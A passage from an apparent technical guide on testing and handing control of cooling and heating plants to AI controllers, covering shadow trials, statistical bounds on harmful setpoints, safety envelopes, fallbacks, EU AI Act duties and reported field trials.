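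A scoring sheet lets strong results make up for weak ones. With ten equally weighted items, an AI can score 90% even though its fallback has failed. Four conditions should therefore be checked separately from any score, and the AI should stay disconnected if it fails any of them.

| Condition | Evidence that meets it |
|---|---|
| Engineers can explain every proposal outside the safety envelope | They reproduce the proposal by replay and find the input or rule that caused it |
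| The fallback works | Operators have switched to it on the real plant, at high load as well as low |
| The AI passes the stability check | It passes for every plant response that the step tests allow, delays included |
| The meters work | Energy, flow and temperature meters have current calibrations and no long gaps |

Suppose the AI's raw output is 3.5 °C when the envelope's minimum is 5 °C. The envelope would block it, so the plant is not at risk. If the cause is a flow reading that dropped to zero, engineers can add a check on that input. If nobody can find the cause, the same fault may also produce wrong setpoints between 5 °C and 10 °C, which the envelope would let through.

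If the fallback is the way the plant already runs, the trial has tested it every day. But Darby and colleagues note that modern control systems can use a different scheme when model predictive control (MPC) is off or fails. A scheme written for that purpose may never have run on the plant, so it needs its own test.

Working energy meters are a condition for handover because the weeks beforehand are the baseline for any later claim of savings, and that baseline can't be measured once the AI is acting. The hotel in Ali and colleagues' trial failed this condition because its energy meter was awaiting repair.

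### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the AI has met 60 load ramps and reviewers judged none of its proposals harmful. If the true chance of a harmful proposal is *p* per ramp, the chance of *n* clean ramps in a row is

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher rate would probably have produced at least one harmful proposal. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is about

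*p = 3 / n*

| Clean, independent events | Highest rate of harm still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The approximation is poor for very small numbers, so the first row uses the exact formula. The bound is an upper limit on the rate of harmful proposals, not an estimate of it. After 60 clean ramps the true rate may well be zero, but the trial can't rule out a rate as high as one in 20.

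The same arithmetic applies to time. A four-week trial with no harmful proposals can't rule out a rate of one every nine days or so. Showing that harmful proposals come less than once a year takes three years without one, which is longer than any project will wait.

A longer trial helps even less with rare events. A plant with two load ramps a day records 300 in five months, but if a chiller trips twice a year, recording 300 trips takes 150 years. Engineers can add cases by replaying old trips through the frozen controller, as long as it wasn't trained on them, but this tests only the setpoints it proposes.

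The bound is too optimistic for two reasons. Ramps on the same hot day are not independent, so together they may provide little more evidence than one ramp. Reviewers also miss some harmful proposals. If they recognise only 80% of them, 60 clean ramps count as only 48, and the bound rises to about 6%.

If one of the 60 proposals is harmful, the bound is nearly 8%. The team will usually then correct the AI, which creates a new version whose count starts at zero. Replay can restore much of that count within days, provided the team didn't use the same events to make the correction.

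### Weighing the other results

Whether a 5% bound is acceptable depends on how often the event occurs and what a wrong setpoint costs. With two ramps a day, the bound allows up to one harmful proposal every ten days. If the envelope limits the damage to €100 each time, the worst case costs €10 a day, which an expected saving of €50 a day easily justifies. If a wrong setpoint could stop a production line at a cost of €20,000, the worst case is €2,000 a day, and 60 clean ramps are far too few. Tightening the envelope is often a cheaper way to reduce the worst case than extending the trial.

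The same comparison should include the other evidence. The plant model gives the expected saving, which the team should discount heavily if the model was fitted only to ordinary records. Blind reviews show how often the AI was wrong and how badly. The team should also count the cost of wear from extra travel and reversals.

The decision also depends on what the plant could use instead of the AI. If a well-tuned rule would get nearly all of the AI's saving, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' simulation of cooling-tower water, the AI's risks are worth taking only for the small extra saving. That is hard to justify at a plant whose staff have little time to look after the AI.

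### Seasons and operating states

The 3/*n* bound applies only to conditions like those in the trial. Darby and colleagues point out that engineers commissioning an MPC controller can observe some combinations of active limits only at certain times of year. In a cooling plant, pumps may reach full speed only on the hottest days. An optimiser that has always been limited by water temperature may then behave quite differently, because a different limit determines the best setpoint.

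A plan should include a table that lists every limit and the number of days each was active. A second table can count days by weather and plant state. A trial from September to November, for example, might give 88 usable days to count.

| Outdoor temperature | One chiller running | Two chillers running | One chiller under repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15 °C | 24 | 0 | 2 |
| 15 to 25 °C | 31 | 11 | 4 |
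| 25 to 30 °C | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Above 30 °C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the team requires at least ten clean days, the AI may act in only four of these twelve combinations. Ten days are enough to reveal a frequent fault but not a rare one, so the envelope still has to limit the damage a rare fault could do.

A fixed rule outside the AI needs to restrict it to tested conditions. According to *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), the car industry's standard ISO 21448 follows this approach. Developers define the conditions a system can handle, detect when it has left them and trigger a safe fallback.

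A few details decide whether this works in a plant:

- The rule should check combinations. Separate limits on temperature and equipment would let the AI act at 28 °C with a chiller under repair, which never happened in the trial.
- Returning control needs a margin. If the AI loses control at 30 °C, it might get it back only after an hour below 28 °C, or control could switch back and forth all afternoon.
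- The rule depends on its own sensors. An outdoor sensor stuck at 24 °C would keep the AI in control on a 33 °C day, so a second reading is worth having.
- The tested range should include the setpoints. If operators never went above 7.5 °C, a proposal of 9 °C takes the plant into new conditions even on a mild day.

Outside the permitted range, the AI can keep running in shadow mode. The team can then add results from next summer's hot days to the table and extend the range one combination at a time.

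### The hotel's automatic rule

Ali and colleagues automated part of this decision. Their service labels a hotel unit as active once the AI has run in shadow mode for at least five hours with a predicted violation rate below 0.40. An operator can also promote a unit by hand. The service demotes a unit automatically when its measured violation rate reaches 0.60.

Five hours contain 60 five-minute cycles. They could all fall between midnight and five in the morning, when there is no sun, few guests are moving about and perhaps no fan restarts. Neighbouring cycles are also so similar that, at a correlation of 0.95, all 60 carry as much information as one or two independent samples. If the service repeats the check every cycle, a poor controller gets a new chance to pass every five minutes.

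The violation rate has to be predicted because, in shadow mode, any violation the sensors measure is caused by the existing control loop. The decision to promote the AI therefore depends on a model's prediction of what the AI would have caused, which an open-loop trial can't check. The unstable valve controller from the earlier example could pass, since its room never strays more than 0.1 °C from target while the operator is in control.

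The thresholds look alarmingly loose, because a unit could be promoted with violations predicted in 23 of 60 cycles. An early simulation of one unit may explain why. Comfort violations in it fell from 57.4% to 42.3% with the AI in control. If the service counts violations in the same way, that AI would have missed promotion despite being an improvement, and the control it replaced was close to the demotion threshold.

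Fixed thresholds therefore reflect how difficult a room is to control as well as how good its controller is. They can also miss harm, since an AI could raise violations from 20% of the time under the existing loop to 55% and stay in control. A better rule would compare the AI with the existing loop in the same room and similar weather, and demote the AI if it did worse by a set margin. The gap between the two thresholds is worth keeping because it stops a unit from switching back and forth.

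Besides this rule, the separate registry of live units and the 10-point limit on valve moves still protect the hotel. Ali and colleagues also set stricter criteria for their newer agent over four weeks, but two of these are relative. The critic's prediction error must fall, so a drop from 28 to 27 would be enough. The share of departures in the physically right direction must be no lower than in the first week, so an agent that is right 30% of the time throughout would meet that criterion. None of the criteria covers behaviour during disturbances.

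### Earned on ordinary days, needed on rare ones

In their list of failure modes for AI agents in energy systems, Zhang and colleagues write that "autonomy is earned under normal conditions but must be redeemed under rare ones". Managers hand over control on the basis of months of normal operation, but the controller's hardest test comes later, in conditions those months did not include, when operators may be out of practice. This objection is hard to dismiss because no trial of realistic length will include enough chiller trips to make the 3/*n* bound small.

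The usual reply is that the AI doesn't have to handle the rare day if it isn't in control then. The envelope limits what the AI can do until the range check removes it from control and the fallback takes over. The team then has to prove that these safeguards work, rather than that the AI can handle rare events. Engineers can't arrange 100 chiller trips, but they can trigger the fallback 100 times at different loads. If all 100 takeovers succeed, the upper bound on the fallback's failure rate falls to 3%.

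Checks can miss a rare condition because it may not look rare. In the accident at the Nanjing air separation plant, a range check would not have flagged the miscalibrated reading. Independent measurements help catch such errors, but no list of checks covers every fault.

The AI can also leave the fallback in a worse starting position than operators ever did. Suppose operators always keep a second chiller running in the afternoon, while the AI turns it off to save power. If the remaining chiller trips, the fallback starts with no cooling, and its past success under the operators is little evidence that it can recover from there. The envelope should therefore limit how much reserve the AI may use up, and some of the takeover tests should start with the least reserve the envelope allows.

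With those additions, the reply is convincing for an office cooling plant, where temperatures change slowly and a mistake mostly reduces comfort. It is much weaker for a boiler or a heavily loaded grid, where the fallback may have only seconds to act. A team may reasonably leave the AI in advisory mode in those systems.

Zhang and colleagues ask for different evidence depending on how much authority the agent has. When it gives advice, engineers must be able to explain which suggestions operators accepted and which they rejected. Before it may act within bounds, its whole course of action must stay within limits, because a plan can pass through an unsafe state and still end in a safe one. At the two highest levels, they want regular drills in which staff withdraw the agent and measure whether people can take over in the time available. Their proposal is for agents built on language models,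 but a plant with a fixed controller could use the same drills, because its operators lose practice just as quickly.

They also recommend treating the level of autonomy like a protection setting, which engineers recheck after relevant changes. For a fixed controller, these changes would include a new version, a replaced chiller or a retuned lower-level loop.

### Who signs

The plant manager, who answers for the consequences, should make the final decision. Before that, the person responsible for each condition should sign for it. For example, a control engineer would sign for the stability check and a metering engineer for the meters. Each can then refuse on one point without judging the whole project. The vendor supplies evidence but doesn't sign, because it benefits if the AI is approved.

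Operators will have to notice when the AI goes wrong and take over, so they should be able to veto the handover if they think the fallback or the training isn't ready. They should also be able to switch the AI off at any time without first giving a reason. A veto on the whole project is harder to justify, because some objections will come from habit or from unnecessarily wide margins. The manager should answer such objections in writing before approving anything.

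Overruling the operators tends to fail in any case. Darby and colleagues report that operators who don't understand a controller typically "pinch" it, setting its upper and lower limits so close together that it stays on but can hardly change anything. They also stress that the company needs someone in-house who can explain the controller's actions. If nobody on the staff can do this, the plant isn't ready to hand over control, however good the trial was.

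The approval can fit on one page. It names the AI version, the setpoints it may change, the permitted range, the envelope, the people who can revoke the approval and an expiry date. The expiry date matters because approval granted in November does not show that the AI should be allowed to act in July.

### What official texts require

None of the official texts described here requires a shadow trial, so an owner who wants one has to write it into the contract with the vendor. But most require or recommend things that a good trial produces, such as logs and a tested way for people to intervene.

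The EU's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Its list of these, reproduced by SpringLex, includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity and in critical digital infrastructure. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, clarifies that a safety component is one that serves to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. AI that only optimises performance doesn't count unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

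A controller that saves energy in an office cooling plant is therefore probably outside the category. A controller for a district heating network is harder to classify, because a failure in January could endanger people, and much depends on whether separate protection would prevent that. The European Commission gives a clear example of a system inside the category, an AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes the Commission's draft guidelines as a narrow test with several conditions that must all be met.

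For systems in the category, the Act requires automatic logging and oversight by people who can override or stop the AI. The company using the system must keep the logs for at least six months. Developers must test the system against metrics and probability thresholds that they set beforehand. A bound like 3/*n* could be useful here, but the Act gives no numbers.

| Date | What changes for AI in energy supply |
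|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk duties start for AI on the list, including critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | They start for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | They cover older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Other high-risk systems already in service when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. An owner whose AI retrains every night should find out early whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

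Technical standards are running late. Only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated that month. It covers developers' quality management, so there was still no harmonised standard for testing robustness or oversight.

The Act allows, but doesn't require, developers to test high-risk AI in real conditions before putting it on the market. A shadow run on a working heating network might count as such a test. If it does, the developer must draw up a plan covering the test's objectives, methods, scope and monitoring (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 60*). According to a compliance vendor's summary, The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60*, the test is approved if the national authority doesn't object within 30 days, unless national law requires explicit approval.

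The time limit could be awkward for an energy plant. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60* allows six months, plus one six-month extension if the developer notifies the authority first. A trial from April to September misses the heating season, so a team that wants a full year of coverage needs the extension.

The guidance on AI in plant control from CISA and its partners is not legally binding. An owner could follow its recommendations on human oversight and staged testing without running the AI in shadow mode.

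CIP-010, a mandatory standard from the North American grid reliability body NERC, requires owners of the most critical control systems to test software changes before using them, either in a test environment or on the working system in a way that minimises harm. These tests check that security controls still work, but do not cover the quality of an AI's setpoints.

Nuclear regulators have so far published mostly principles. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2023 AI plan describes four levels of autonomy, from software that informs a human decision to operation without human intervention, and says that higher levels may need closer scrutiny. A 2024 paper by the American, British and Canadian regulators starts from existing nuclear safety engineering and doesn't prescribe a sequence of trials.

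## Handing over control in stages

At handover, the AI's first executed setpoint should equal the one already in use. If the water setpoint is 7 °C and the AI proposes 8 °C, the program that sends setpoints to the plant starts at 7 °C and moves up in small steps. With a limit of 0.25 °C every ten minutes, the move takes 40 minutes, so operators can see how the pumps respond at 7.25, 7.5 and 7.75 °C.

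### The switch itself

The AI's inputs must also be correct when it takes control. Tracking keeps its accumulated error consistent with the executed setpoint, but an AI with a longer memory needs time to adjust. For example, the hotel agent's inputs would still include the old loop's commands for its first 100 minutes in control. Engineers should watch that period closely but exclude it from any comparison.

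The hotel's 10-point limit on valve moves suits a handover because it also applies to the agent's first move. Ali and colleagues add a rule that holds the valve for three cycles and ignores changes below 2%. Limits can also differ by direction. If water that is too cold is safer than water that is too hot, the program might allow a drop of 1 °C per step but a rise of only 0.25 °C.

One way to give the AI partial control is to average its moves with the operator's. This can hide instability, as happens when operators apply only half of each recommended move. The unstable AI in the earlier valve example would look excellent until it had full control.

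A narrow band is better. Suppose the same AI can move the valve freely within 0.2 points of its resting position. The room temperature then swings by only about 0.05 °C either side of its target, because the valve stops at its limits. Nobody in the room would notice, but the log would show the valve jumping from one limit to the other every five minutes.

Starting with one unit also limits the damage, but it doesn't test how several AI-controlled units will interact. Suppose two valves cool the same room, and each can be controlled by an AI with a gain of 2. The room is stable when one valve is under AI control and the other is fixed, because the factor is −0.1, but when both are under AI control, the gains add up to 4 and the room becomes unstable. Each increase in the number of AI-controlled units is therefore a new test.

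### The watchdog, the way back and the first hours

For the watchdog, the AI's program raises a counter each time it finishes a calculation. The plant's controller switches to the fallback if the counter doesn't change for, say, three cycles. The check should run in the plant's controller because a check on the AI's computer could crash along with the AI. The counter should rise only when the AI has used fresh readings, or an AI that keeps recalculating from hour-old data will appear to be working properly.

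Operators need one switch that returns every setpoint to the fallback and works without the network. If the AI also chooses which chillers run, the same switch must return chiller selection to the fallback. Setpoints usually need to change faster during this return than the AI is allowed to change them, so that an overheating building doesn't go 40 minutes without colder water. Operators should use the switch once in the first hour of AI control, while nothing is wrong, so that they have practiced taking over from the AI before an emergency.

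An ordinary weekday morning with a moderate load is a good time to start giving the AI control. One operator can watch the AI while another runs the rest of the plant, with a control engineer and someone who knows the AI's code in the room. The first hours should expose crashes, wrong units and fast oscillations, but slower problems appear later. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025), a learning controller heated an occupied house, and the first complaint of cold came on the second day. Someone should be on call through at least the first night, the first morning start-up and the first weekend.

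### Three ways to measure the first live runs

| Design | What it handles well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate days or weeks | Slow changes in the plant and its use | Heat and settings carry over at each switch |
| Twin units side by side | Weather, since both units have the same | The twins may differ or affect each other |
| Regression baseline | Plants that can't keep switching controllers | Errors if the building's use changes |

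The best-known example of alternating controllers by day is a pair of trials by DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes three-month tests at two sites, with the AI in control one day and the existing rules the next. The researchers dropped the first two hours after each handover, compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load, and weighted the differences by the time spent in each condition. Because a week has an odd number of days, strict alternation gives each controller every day of the week once a fortnight.

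Two-hour turns may be too short for a building that stores a lot of heat, especially if the AI deliberately cools it overnight. Researchers at Berkeley Lab alternated controllers weekly when they first tested model predictive control (MPC) in an office building, as Zanetti, Blum and colleagues (2026) report in *Implementation Lessons and Future Pathways for Scalable Model Predictive Control*. Longer turns reduce the carry-over of heat from one turn to the next but leave fewer switches, so one unusual week has more influence on the results.

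Twin units need a period under the same control before the AI takes over one of them. If unit A normally uses 4% more energy than unit B but uses 3% less once the AI controls it, the saving is 1 − 0.97/1.04, or about 7%. Swapping the controllers halfway through the trial then checks whether the saving moves to unit B with the AI. A damper fault or air flowing between the twins can spoil the comparison, as CERN's pair of air handling units showed.

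### How long a regression baseline takes

A regression baseline predicts how much energy the building would have used under its old control, given the weather. The hotel project calculates the length of its live pilot from a relation in Guideline 14, a standard method for measuring energy savings published by ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers:

*relative uncertainty = t × 1.26 × CV × √((n/n′)(1 + 2/n)/m) / F*

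Here *F* is the saving as a fraction of energy use, and *CV* is the baseline's typical daily error as a fraction of average use. The baseline was fitted to *n* days, which carry as much information as *n′* independent ones, and the AI is in control for *m* days. The value of *t* is 1 for 68% confidence and about 2 for 95%.

Ali and colleagues use a daily error of 8.6%, 365 days of data and a day-to-day correlation of 0.70, which gives an effective number of independent days (*n′*) of about 64. With these values, measuring a 10% saving to within half its size at 68% confidence takes about four weeks, and measuring a 5% saving equally well takes about four months.

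That is a modest standard of proof, since a result of 10% ± 5 percentage points would meet it with about one chance in three that the true saving is outside the range. At 95% confidence, the same four weeks give a range from about zero to 20%. The baseline's error matters just as much, and it varied in the hotel project's tests. The table applies the formula to three of the errors from those tests, with everything else unchanged.

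| Baseline's daily error | 10% saving, 68% confidence | 5% saving, 68% confidence | 10% saving, 95% confidence | 5% saving, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | 15 days | 61 days | 59 days | 234 days |
| 8.6% | 27 days | 107 days | 103 days | 411 days |
| 13.1% | 62 days | 248 days | 239 days | 954 days |

These errors come from the project's second hotel. The shadow run is taking place at the first, which may be easier or harder to predict.

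The formula is also valid only if the baseline's errors are random. In one 43-day check, the baseline's total was off by 7.85% because the hotel had changed. In December 2025, the hotel used 26% more energy than a year earlier at the same peak outdoor-air heat content. A 7.85% error could create or hide most of a 10% saving, and a longer pilot wouldn't correct it. Alternating the controllers daily offers some protection because such a change affects both, and the hotel project plans to do this in its live pilot. However, 27 days under the AI would then take nearly eight weeks.

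### Four controllers in live operation

The AI in the DeepMind trials chose up to 12 settings for each of two chiller plants every five minutes. One plant served a university campus and the other a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI controller for the fans and water valves of air-cooling units in two server rooms at a Chinese data centre. The researchers trained it on 15 to 20 months of operating records, without a simulator. The data centre's operator let it control four units in each room at first, then six, then all ten or eleven.

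The Berkeley controller ran four rooftop units serving two floors of offices. It used a building model and forecasts of weather and prices to plan 24 hours ahead. In the Indiana house, Mulayim and colleagues tested MPC one winter and a reinforcement learning controller two winters later. Each controller adjusted a heat pump's thermostat once an hour.

| Trial | Time under the new controller | Comparison | Reported saving |
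|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Alternate days for three months at each site | Existing rules, tuned beforehand | 9% and 13% of the chiller plants' energy |
| Zhan and colleagues | Over 2,000 hours during 2024 | The units' PID loops, on other dates | 14% to 21% of the air-cooling units' energy per unit of server energy |
| Zanetti and colleagues | 104 days between 2020 and 2025 | Existing rules, in separate blocks | About 40% of energy in 2020, and 45% of energy and 61% of cost in 2023–24 |
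| Mulayim and colleagues | 23 usable days for each controller | 65 days at the occupants' setpoints, with a regression on outdoor temperature | 20.9% with reinforcement learning, 18.1% with MPC |

The DeepMind trials have the strongest design, and the tuned rules made them a fairly hard test. The AI saved least in hot weather and at high load, when equipment runs near its limits and the controller has few choices. Both trials took place between seasons. Luo and colleagues see the varied weather as a reason to expect similar results all year, but their breakdown suggests that a midsummer trial would have found smaller savings. They also retrained the AI every day, so no single version produced all the savings.

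The data centre's 21% figure is less certain because it compares one day in November, with all units under AI control, to a few hours of PID control in May. Zhan and colleagues also show a clear drop in the units' energy use just after the November switch, so the AI probably does reduce energy use. In a longer test of four units, the AI ran for 14 days and the PID loops for the next 14, and the AI used less energy at every server load. The AI broke no temperature limits in any of the live tests.

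The percentage covers only the air-cooling units, which in one room drew about 25 kW to cool 550 kW of servers. The AI tended to slow the fans and open the water valves a little more, which could make the chillers elsewhere in the building work harder. The temperature of the incoming water and the speed of its pumps hardly changed, which is reassuring, but the study does not report the chillers' energy use.

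At Berkeley, the baseline changed between tests. In 2020, the old control ran the fans at nearly constant speed all year, with no schedule for empty hours. The building's staff then used what they learned from the MPC tests to add schedules and improve fan control. The later 45% saving was measured against these improved rules, but by then the MPC could also switch units on at night, so the two percentages don't show how the controller itself progressed. The 2020 result does show that a live trial can lead to better ordinary rules.

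The 95% confidence intervals for the house savings are wide, at 2.6% to 38.3% for reinforcement learning and 4.4% to 30.9% for MPC, and the two did not differ significantly. Much of the reinforcement learning controller's saving came from a colder house, which averaged 18.3 °C compared with 19.9 °C in the baseline period. When Mulayim and colleagues also adjusted for indoor temperature, the savings fell to 8.0% for reinforcement learning and 11.3% for MPC. A pilot report should give the service delivered, such as room temperature, alongside the energy saved.

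### What the earlier tests foresaw

None of these studies reports a shadow run in enough detail to compare its predictions with the live results, but they do show what other tests caught and missed.

Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator and describe no shadow run. They did test the neural network that predicted the effects of the AI's actions. In one test, they took a recorded moment with the chillers set to 42 °F (5.6 °C), changed only that setpoint by half a degree Fahrenheit, and checked whether the predicted energy use changed as engineers expected. In early versions, the AI's actions had no effect on the predictions. Errors on recorded data were still low because the existing rules had rarely varied those actions. The average score on a few dozen such tests became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new version.

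The tests didn't reveal conflicts between constraints. The AI had 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the plant's readings, and in some live cycles these left it with no permitted action. When the team compared the AI's decisions with those of the rules, they also found several cases where the rules had led to a good action that the AI's constraints forbade. Both problems can be seen in the AI's proposals, so a shadow run would probably have caught many of them before the AI had any control.

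Another of the team's problems was that the network couldn't learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use, even with about ten times as much data from the rules as from the AI. A shadow run would not have solved this. The team solved it by training only on data from periods when the AI was in control and varying its actions.

Zhan and colleagues used "open-loop inspections" and estimates from recorded data to choose which models to deploy. They give no duration, pass mark or results for the inspections, so readers cannot tell whether the inspections predicted the good live performance.

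To smooth the commands, their software averages the AI's latest output with the previous four, which also delays the response. In the valve example, averaging over five steps lowers the highest stable gain from 3.8 to about 2.2, so a stability check before handover has to include the smoothing.

Zanetti and colleagues mention functional testing and commissioning but no shadow run. The functional tests in March 2025 showed that some data queries took minutes or even hours. The worst live failure happened during a nearby wildfire, when staff closed the outdoor air dampers but the controller kept planning as if it had outdoor air and malfunctioned. The team then added a wildfire mode that sets the available outdoor air to zero.

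Failed compressors caused a similar problem. On a warm day in March 2025, the controller still relied on cooling that two rooftop units couldn't provide. The next day, with the units' limits corrected to 0% and 50% of capacity, the controller drew in cold air all night and kept the offices more comfortable around midday. A shadow run would have revealed these weaknesses only if the fire or the compressor failure had happened during it. Replaying old data with the dampers marked as shut, or a compressor as failed, could have revealed them at any time.

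The house is the clearest example of a controller that tested well offline and then had a problem in live use. Mulayim and colleagues trained the learning controller on a month of records to imitate the existing one, and they report no live shadow run. They chose the version that best matched the old controller's power use, with an error of 0.11 kW. But the setpoints in the records were mostly constant, and the new controller initially gave almost no weight to keeping the house warm. The house became cold on the first day, after which the controller quickly learned to give temperature more weight. A fixed minimum setpoint of 17 °C limited the harm. Replaying the records with the indoor temperature lowered by two degrees would probably have exposed the weak response beforehand.

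Some of the house's problems could appear only in closed loop. The controller planned how much power the heat pump should use, but it could send only a temperature to the thermostat, so the heat pump often used a different amount. Communication and measurement faults also interrupted the trial five times, for a total of about seven days. Two more complaints of cold came in mid-February, when the house was at 18 °C, the temperature the occupants had asked for at that hour, which suggests that the target was wrong even though the controller had met it.

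*Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) reports a more recent demonstration, in which Purdue University engineers adjusted a nuclear reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, a first in the United States. The article's summary mentions neither an AI controller nor an earlier open-loop run. Automatic control doesn't require AI, so this result is not evidence of how well open-loop trials predict an AI's behaviour.

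### Letting the AI act only where it does better

An AI may beat the incumbent in some conditions and lose in others, so a team could give it control only where it is better. Gassert and Althoff (2024), in *Stepping Out of the Shadows*, let a reinforcement learning agent work this out for itself. In one version, the agent predicts the total reward *Q* that would follow each controller's action in the current state *s*, and it takes over when

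*Q(s, agent's action) > Q(s, incumbent's action)*

In the other version, the agent has an extra output for requesting control. Gassert and Althoff call this training "in shadow mode", but the agent's actions take effect whenever it takes over, so by the definitions used for plant trials it is in closed loop part of the time.

The idea was tested in a simple simulation where a point has to reach a goal on a flat square. The incumbent controller always heads straight for the goal and gets stuck if an obstacle is in the way. The agent learned to take over mainly behind the obstacle and to hand back control once the point was clear of it. The combination did better than the incumbent alone, even though the incumbent still made over 90% of the moves. An agent trained without the incumbent mostly failed.

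Letting the agent take over only when it predicts a better result would appeal to a plant because operators would keep control wherever they already do well. But this relies on the agent's own prediction, which can be wrong. Suppose its action is actually worse than the operators' by 1 unit of reward, and the error in its predicted advantage has a standard deviation of 3 units. It will then take over in 37% of such situations. Requiring a predicted advantage of at least 6 units reduces this to 1%, but the agent will then take over only 25% of the time when its action is better by 4 units.

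The problem is worst early in training. Gassert and Althoff found that the version based on *Q* used more of the agent's actions then, because its predictions began as random numbers. In their simulation, a point that hit the obstacle just stayed where it was, but in a boiler it would be unacceptable to give an agent the most control when it is least trained.

Frequent switching can also destabilise a plant even if both controllers are stable. Let *y* be the deviation in air temperature and *w* the deviation in water temperature, both in °C. Suppose the next values of *y* and *w* are *0.5y + 2w* and *0.5w* under the incumbent, and *0.5y* and *2y + 0.5w* under the AI. Either controller alone brings both deviations back to zero. If they alternate every step, starting with the AI, an air deviation of 0.1 °C grows to 1.9 °C in four steps. In this example, keeping each controller in charge for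 at least ten steps keeps the plant stable.

A safer way for a plant to hand over control in stages is to use measured results instead of the agent's predictions. After an alternate-day pilot, engineers can sort the savings by temperature and load, as in the DeepMind trials, and leave the AI in control only in the conditions where it saved energy. They need a second round of testing to confirm the choice, because with 20 sets of conditions and no real difference between the controllers, the AI would appear better in about ten by chance.

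### When to return to shadow mode

A change to the AI or the plant calls for new tests, and which ones come first depends on what changed.

| Change | What to do before the AI has full control again |
|---|---|
| New AI version | Replay past events, then run it in shadow mode beside the version in control |
| Replaced or repaired equipment | Repeat the step test and stability check, then restart in a narrow band |
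| Recalibrated sensor | Replay recent data with the corrected readings and compare the proposals |
| Drift with no known cause | Switch to the fallback and keep the AI in shadow mode until engineers find the cause |

When a new version runs in shadow mode, engineers compare its setpoints with those of the old version, which is still in control. Close agreement mainly shows that little has changed, so engineers should concentrate on the disagreements. The retraining schedule has to leave time for this. Zhan and colleagues suggest retraining every few months, which leaves time for two weeks in shadow mode. The DeepMind trials, with a new version every day, did not have that time and relied on automated tests.

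The hotel's newer agent could have the same problem once it goes live. Its software can swap in a new version between two decisions and restore the old one by copying a file, so a bad update is easy to undo once someone notices it. But a version trained overnight would take control after being tested only on recorded data. Releasing one new version a month, after two weeks in shadow mode, would make the agent adapt more slowly but provide live evidence on each version before it takes control.

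New equipment can make an unchanged AI unstable. In the valve example, an AI with a gain of 3 has a factor of −0.6. If a replacement valve cools the room by 0.8 °C per point instead of 0.5 °C, the factor becomes −1.5 and the deviations grow. A shadow run alone would not reveal this, so the step test has to come first.

Changes in outside services matter too. Between the first and second rounds of tests at Berkeley, the team had to replace its source of weather forecasts and its connection to the building's plug-load data. Zanetti and colleagues put the work on software and data services for the second round at 40 person-days, with another 25 for testing, deployment and monitoring. A new forecast may have the same format as the old one but different errors, so it also needs a shadow run.

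Drift is harder to notice because it happens gradually. Luo and colleagues describe chillers that slowly lost efficiency as their heat exchangers became dirty, then improved at once after cleaning. The chillers' temperature sensors also drifted. When only one chiller is running, the sensor at its outlet and the one in the common pipe should give nearly the same reading, so software can check the difference automatically. Other signs of drift are a growing error in the AI's predictions and more frequent clipping by the safety envelope. Each sign needs a threshold, set in advance, at which the AI hands back control.

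Detecting drift in the savings also requires some recent days without the AI. At the hotel project's second site, retraining the baseline on a longer history of 607 such days cut its total error on a test period from 6.05% to 1.38%. A plant could run on the fallback for one day every two weeks, on a different weekday each time. This would reduce a 10% saving by about 0.7 percentage points and give operators regular practice at running the plant themselves.
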